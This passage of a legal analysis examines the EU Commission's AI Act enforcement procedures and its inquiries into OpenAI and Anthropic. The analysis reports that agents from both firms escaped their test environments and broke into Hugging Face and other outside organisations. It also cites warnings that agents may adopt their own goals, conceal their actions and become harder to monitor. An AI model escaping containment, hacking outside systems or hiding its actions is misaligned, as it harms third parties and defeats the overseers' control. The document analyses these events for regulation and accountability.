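| January 2028 | The Commission opens a proceeding | January 2033 |
| March 2032 | The Commission sends another information request | February 2037 |

The last step would have extended the period to March 2037, but the ten-year limit ends it in February 2037. If Norvik challenged a decision and the case spent three years in court, the limit would move to February 2040.

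If an infringement continues, the five years begin only when it ends. If Norvik published no summary of its training content until June 2028, the Commission would have until June 2033 even if it took no investigative step. The Commission might also argue that Norvik's answer remained incomplete until Norvik supplied the missing reports, in which case the dates in the table would be later too.

The Commission has five years to collect a fine from the day the decision becomes final. Each attempt to enforce payment restarts this period, and the regulation sets no limit on the total time. The period pauses while the Commission gives the provider time to pay or a court suspends enforcement.

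### What the consultation changed

The Commission published its draft on 12 March 2026 and took comments until 9 April (PPC Land, 2026). The Actuarial Association of Europe's *Response to the European Commission Consultation on the Draft Implementing Regulation* (2026) welcomed the draft as well structured. *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), by the law firm CMS, was more cautious and advised providers to prepare early because of the Commission's broad access powers and the "tightly structured defence rights".

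The main changes in the final text favour providers or make the experts more independent:

| Subject | Draft | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reply | At least 14 days | At least 21 days |
| Extent of model access | A broad list of methods | A similar list, but access must suit the evaluation's objectives |
| Records of the Commission's access | Providers may have to "disable and remove" logging | Providers may have to disable logging |
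| Outside experts | No declaration of interests and no formal way for providers to object | A declaration, written observations by providers and rules on dismissal |
| Reopening a case | "At any time" | Those words are gone, but the list of reasons remains open |

CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association of technology companies, had asked for at least four weeks to reply and up to two months in complex cases. It had also asked that the Commission be able to waive the page limit and that investigative steps pause the limitation period rather than restart it. The Commission did not fully accept any of these requests.

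The dispute over model weights was more serious. BSA (2026), a software industry group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, argued that weights are a prime target for hostile states and criminals, and that evaluators can work through controlled access. It added that the code of practice does not require signatories to give evaluators the weights. The Commission kept weights on the list. But access must now suit the evaluation, so Norvik could contest a demand for its weights if evaluators could answer the same question through the API.

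The companies also objected to switching off logs. CCIA Europe argued that it conflicts with the provider's duty to protect a model with systemic risk. Uuk, who works for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, supported the rule because a provider that watches the tests could adapt its model to pass them. Both concerns are reasonable, and which matters more depends on the evaluators' access to the model. Switching off logs does little harm when evaluators only send questions to the model, but when they can access the weights, the logs may be the provider's best way to notice a theft. BSA proposed that both sides agree on a logging method in advance. The adopted rule is compatible with this, because the Commission may have logs disabled only "to the extent necessary".

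BSA also warned that a provider may not control the computers on which its model runs, especially if anyone can download the model. The final text does not restrict the Commission's access to only the infrastructure that the provider controls. But a provider that could not give access to someone else's data centre would have a good defence against a fine, since it would have acted neither intentionally nor negligently.

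Uuk's other requests mostly failed. He wanted the Commission to publish summaries of its evaluations. He also wanted it to keep complainants' identities secret by default, because a firm that depends on a model could lose access to it after complaining. The adopted text requires neither. The software firm that complained about Norvik would have to claim confidentiality itself, and the Commission could reject the claim.

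### Can the Commission order interim measures?

CCIA Europe argued that the Commission had given itself a power that the AI Act does not grant. It said the Act and the Market Surveillance Regulation allow such orders only against AI systems. An implementing regulation can fill in details of a law but cannot add to it, as the Court of Justice confirmed in *Parliament v Commission* (2014), a case about the EU's network of employment services.

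The text supports this objection. Article 101(6) authorises the Commission to adopt "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for proceedings that may end in a fine. An order that takes a model off the market is hard to describe as either. In the Digital Services Act, by contrast, the legislators included both the power to order interim measures and fines for disobeying them. The preamble to the implementing regulation does not explain where the power comes from, and mentions only that the Commission may investigate and "request measures" before it opens a case.

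The Commission could reply that Article 93 lets it request a model's withdrawal. It could also cite *Camera Care* (1980), in which the Court of Justice held that the Commission could order interim measures in competition cases, although the regulation then in force did not mention them. The Court reasoned that the Commission could not otherwise prevent irreparable damage before its final decision. That reasoning is weaker here because Article 93 already gives the Commission a way to act early.

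A separate interim order is therefore open to challenge and would be hard to enforce. Ground (c) for a fine covers failure to comply with a measure "requested under Article 93", so it would not cover an order that rests only on the implementing regulation. The Commission would be safer using Article 93 for urgent cases too, because it would then have an express basis in the Act and could fine a provider that refused to comply.

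CCIA Europe's complaint that providers have no right to a hearing is less convincing. The interim-measures clause does not mention a hearing, but Article 94 of the Act would give Norvik the right to one beforehand or, if the matter was too urgent, soon afterwards.

Uuk, by contrast, called it arbitrary that the Commission can order interim measures only before it opens a proceeding, since a danger can also appear during a long investigation. The Commission left the clause unchanged. It can still request measures under Article 93 after the opening, which is another reason for it to rely on that article.

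### Is a written defence enough?

BSA objected that providers can defend themselves only in writing. In competition cases, a company can ask for an oral hearing, which an independent hearing officer conducts. BSA argued that written submissions may not be enough in disputes about a model's design, training and risks.

The European Commission says that short written observations reconcile efficient proceedings with the right to be heard. This choice is probably lawful, because EU law does not generally require an oral hearing before an authority decides. The Digital Services Act does not provide for one either. Norvik can argue its case orally before the General Court, but only after the decision, when it may already have had to pay or provide a guarantee. An earlier hearing could also prevent mistakes. If Norvik and the evaluators disagree about whether a test showed a real danger, an hour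 of questions might resolve the disagreement even if a 50-page reply cannot.

The restrictions on access to the file are a stronger ground for objection. Much of the evidence against a model provider will come from the provider, which already knows its own documents, so the restrictions matter most when the Commission relies on complaints, rival laboratories or its own tests. An outside expert may not know Norvik's model well enough to spot an error that its engineers would see at once, and is not allowed to show them the evidence. Norvik might also never see the results of a successful test by the AI Office if the Commission treated them as an internal document.

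In *Aalborg Portland* (2004), a cement cartel case, the Court of Justice held that a company denied access to a favourable document need only show that it could have used the document in its defence. Norvik could rely on that rule if the Commission withheld a favourable test, but it would first have to find out that the test existed.

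## The first information requests and the OpenAI and Anthropic investigation

The Commission first used its powers over general-purpose models on 24 August 2026, three weeks after they took effect, when the AI Office sent providers formal requests for information. This date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Other reports give 26 August or 1 September. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, online by Wednesday 26 August, quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, as saying that the Commission had first used the powers that week. That fits Monday 24 August, and the later dates probably reflect when the news spread.

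### Who received the requests and what they asked

Virkkunen did not name the recipients. Constantin reports that on 9 October she told the Act's scientific panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. Mätzler writes that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55, which implies that other providers also received requests, but with only the basic questions. The two accounts are compatible if Virkkunen was referring to the security questions.

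Those questions asked about security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. They also covered evaluation by outsiders and how companies monitor the use of their models. Euractiv reports an "avalanche" of separate requests about copyright, which may well have gone to more companies because the copyright duty applies to every provider.

The AI Office titled the document "Simple request for information". Unlike a simple request under the Digital Services Act, this one can lead to a fine if the provider does not reply. A reply two days late would hardly justify a large fine, but a misleading one might. In 2017 the Commission fined Facebook €110 million for misleading answers during its review of the WhatsApp takeover, under a law that limited such fines to 1% of turnover.

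A request does not mean that the Commission suspects the recipient of anything. Nemko Digital, a certification firm, makes this point about the August requests, though it also sees a move away from guidance and dialogue. Mätzler, who found the earlier supervision very cooperative, reads the requests as a sign that the AI Office now expects providers to have their documentation, their EU representative and their compliance with the code of practice in order.

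### The agents that left their test environments

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet during tests and entered the systems of three outside organisations. It later confirmed a fourth case.

Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), whose account Constantin relays. The German news agency dpa had already reported the demand by 9 October in dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), the day Virkkunen convened the scientific panel to discuss the incidents.

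The panel then contributed questions. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, the AI Office asked the two companies about every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had since changed in their risk assessment and their safety and security practices. The Office also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, which summarises an article in the news outlet Rapporteur.

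Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings were in preparation. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, repeated the report and the reply on 6 December without newer information. Both can be true, since officials can prepare a case while they read the replies.

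### Does the research exemption cover the incidents?

Article 2(8) excludes from the Act any research, testing or development of AI models before they are placed on the market. Lawyers argue that the Act therefore does not apply, because both companies were testing models when the agents escaped. The three main replies to this argument differ in strength.

The simplest reason the exemption might not apply is that some of the models were already on the market. It covers only what happens "prior to" a model being placed on the market, so a company must comply with the Act when it tests a model it already sells. The Next Web reports that two OpenAI models took part in the Hugging Face breach, including Sol, which it calls OpenAI's flagship. A flagship model is usually already on sale, but the Commission would need the date on which Sol became available in the EU.

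The exemption may cover some of Anthropic's incidents but not others. An unsigned article, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, lists Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model with no public name as the models involved. If that is right, the exemption could protect Anthropic's tests of the research model but not its tests of a model that customers in Europe were already using.

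A company would have a weak defence if it argued that it tested a special version of its model, for example one without the usual safeguards, and had never sold that version. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a provider's further development of a model as part of the same model's life cycle, so an altered copy does not ordinarily count as a new model. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but if altered copies did count as new models, a provider could escape its duties by changing a model slightly before each test.

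The second reply rests on Article 55(1)(b), which requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as its sale or use. Similarly, the people who spoke to Bloomberg said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exemption.

Article 55 and Article 2(8) seem to conflict, but a court can reconcile them. According to the preamble to the Act, research before release does not remove the duty to comply once the company places the model on the market. On that reading, the exemption protects the test itself, but the company's risk assessment at release must cover what went wrong during development. If a laboratory's model hacked another firm in June and went on sale in September, the assessment would have to include the hack. This reading gives the word "development" a purpose without making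 the exemption meaningless, but it does not cover a model that the company never releases.

Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, which draws on Euronews, reports a Commission official as saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing. According to the official, the Act does apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

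The text of the Act hardly supports that view, though it makes practical sense because legislators exempted research on the assumption that it stays in the laboratory. The exemption in Article 2(8) depends on whether the model has reached the market, which happens when a company supplies it for distribution or use, and a break-in doesn't supply the model to anyone. The official could point to the last sentence of Article 2(8), which takes "testing in real world conditions" out of the exemption. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data, and nobody at OpenAI intended its models to attack Hugging Face.

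The Commission might also cite *Intel* (2017), in which the Court of Justice accepted that EU competition law can apply to conduct abroad that foreseeably has immediate and substantial effects in the EU. The case would help the Commission answer the objection that the tests took place in California, but it would not help against the exemption, which applies to research wherever it takes place.

OpenAI's own conduct slightly weakens the argument that the Act does not apply. Euractiv reported earlier that OpenAI had notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act. The notice would not decide the case, because a company may notify an authority out of caution without conceding that it had to. But it would still be awkward for OpenAI to argue later that the Act did not apply to the hack.

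### Can the Commission fine conduct from before August 2026?

Even if the exemption does not apply, the companies have a second defence. They disclosed the incidents before 2 August 2026, when the Commission's power to fine them began, although Article 55 already bound them.

The Act's bans on certain AI practices also applied before the penalties for violating them. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Two EU countries probe AI Act’s bans, but legal challenges loom*, reported that two member states were already investigating six possible violations, and that fines could face legal challenges because of this gap.

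The Commission would probably lose if it tried to fine a breach that had ended by July 2026. The companies would rely on Article 49 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which forbids a heavier penalty than the one that applied when the offence took place. The EU courts also apply this principle to competition fines. The Commission might reply that the companies could have foreseen the fines, because Article 101 had been public since 2024. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), a case about a cartel in heating pipes, the Court of Justice allowed the Commission to apply a stricter new method of calculating fines to old infringements, because companies could have foreseen the change. But the law had already allowed fines up to the same ceiling when those companies broke it. In July 2026 no fine yet applied to model providers, and the legislators had deliberately chosen a later start date for fines.

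The Commission could, however, fine a company for a breach that continued after 2 August. If a company's risk assessment still ignored the danger of escape in September, for example, the fine could cover the period since 2 August, and the events of July would be evidence that the company knew of the danger. The AI Office's question about what the companies have changed therefore matters especially, because the answers may show whether a breach continued. Anthropic has a possible defence because, according to the unsigned article, it suspended all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, ten days before the power to fine began.

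The Commission can still ask about events before that date, because new procedural powers normally apply to earlier facts as soon as they take effect. An incomplete answer in October about a test in April would therefore be a new infringement, committed when the Commission could already impose fines.

The theories would use different grounds of Article 101 and need different evidence:

| Theory | Ground | What the Commission would have to prove | Main difficulty |
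|---|---|---|---|
| The company was testing a model already on the EU market | (a), through Article 55 | The model was on sale and posed a systemic risk, and the company's assessment or safeguards fell short after 2 August | The company may have corrected the failings in time |
| The company released a model without dealing with risks from its development | (a), through Article 55(1)(b) | The company knew or should have known of the risk and left it out of its assessment | Does not reach unreleased models |
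| The escape affected the EU market | (a), through Article 55 | The escape had an effect in the EU and a breach continued after 2 August | The wording of Article 2(8) |
| The company answered a request late, incompletely or misleadingly | (b) | A missed deadline, or a particular error or omission | None if the replies are complete and on time |
| The company refuses a safety measure or access to its model | (c) or (d) | A valid request and a refusal | No such request to either company is publicly known |

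In every case the Commission must also prove intention or negligence. Under ground (a) it could draw on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), which summarises a brief by 40 UN-convened experts on the Hugging Face breach. The experts' default interpretation is that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked, which is close to an ordinary description of negligence. They also warn that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal their actions. Researchers had described this danger for years, and after July no large laboratory could call it unforeseeable. That would weaken OpenAI's case if it cited the experts' warning to argue that nobody could have predicted the behaviour, as it might.

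An escape does not by itself prove a breach, because a careful company can still have an accident. The Commission would have to show what a competent laboratory would have done differently, which requires technical work as well as legal argument.

### Staff and American pressure

The AI Office will find that work hard with only about 40 safety staff. Staffing and budget constraints have hampered enforcement, according to a New York Times article summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs to find its incidents, according to the unsigned article. A staff that size cannot repeat such a search at several companies, so the office has to rely largely on what the companies report.

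The AI Office has help from a scientific panel of 60 experts, and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, supports the Commission's cybersecurity unit, according to Agence Europe. Mätzler reports that the office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers. This could matter more than extra staff if a company leaves something out of its replies. For example, an employee could hand over a test report that the company withheld, which could be the evidence for a fine under ground (b).

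Before the press reported the October requests, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. In an open letter that Uuk summarises in the November newsletter, The Future Society and other groups ask the EU to go beyond information requests and use evaluations, market removal and fines where necessary. They also ask it to build the capacity to check companies' claims about matters such as computing power and test results. This capacity is urgently needed because the Commission can hardly defend a large fine in court if its only evidence is the company's own account.

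Both companies under investigation are American, and the United States opposes international regulation of AI. President Trump has called the existential risks of AI a "hoax". The New York Times reported in September that von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided whether to tighten regulation, given the possible economic and geopolitical harm.

The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November US elections, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. According to Uuk, the Financial Times reported that the EU was renewing its push for a global AI agreement as a result. The election results could make the Commission bolder, since some in Washington might now sympathise with a case against a laboratory, but they could also make it more cautious while it seeks American support for the agreement. Opening proceedings does little diplomatic harm compared with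 a fine of hundreds of millions of euros, so the pressure on the Commission will probably be strongest near the end of a case.

### Which risks should come first?

The AI Office has so few staff that it also has to decide which dangers to pursue first. The two investigations concern loss of control and cyberattacks, and the open letter argues for that emphasis. It says the latest models have acquired dangerous hacking abilities and that AI systems have already attacked European computer systems. On this view, the office should use its specialists where a failure could do the most damage and no other regulator has the expertise.

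Digital rights groups have long objected to that ranking. When experts drafted the code of practice in 2025, the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe criticised them for making it largely optional to assess risks to fundamental rights. The final code requires signatories to assess four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for further systemic risks, but discrimination and privacy are not on the compulsory list.

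The Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights, so the Commission could not lawfully treat such harm as outside Article 55. But it is often hard to prove that such harm is a systemic risk, because it must also be specific to the most capable models and able to spread at scale. A chatbot that treats job applicants unfairly may break other laws without meeting that test.

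Other regulators can take on part of the work. The Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface, whose analysis Uuk summarises in the October newsletter, now regards that law as the main instrument for ChatGPT's risks to fundamental rights, elections and minors. But it does not regulate how companies train models or directly bind developers. Böswald recommends that the teams enforcing the Digital Services Act and the AI Act connect their risk assessments. The AI Office could then assign its specialists to the escape cases first, provided it takes over when the other team traces a harm back to the model.
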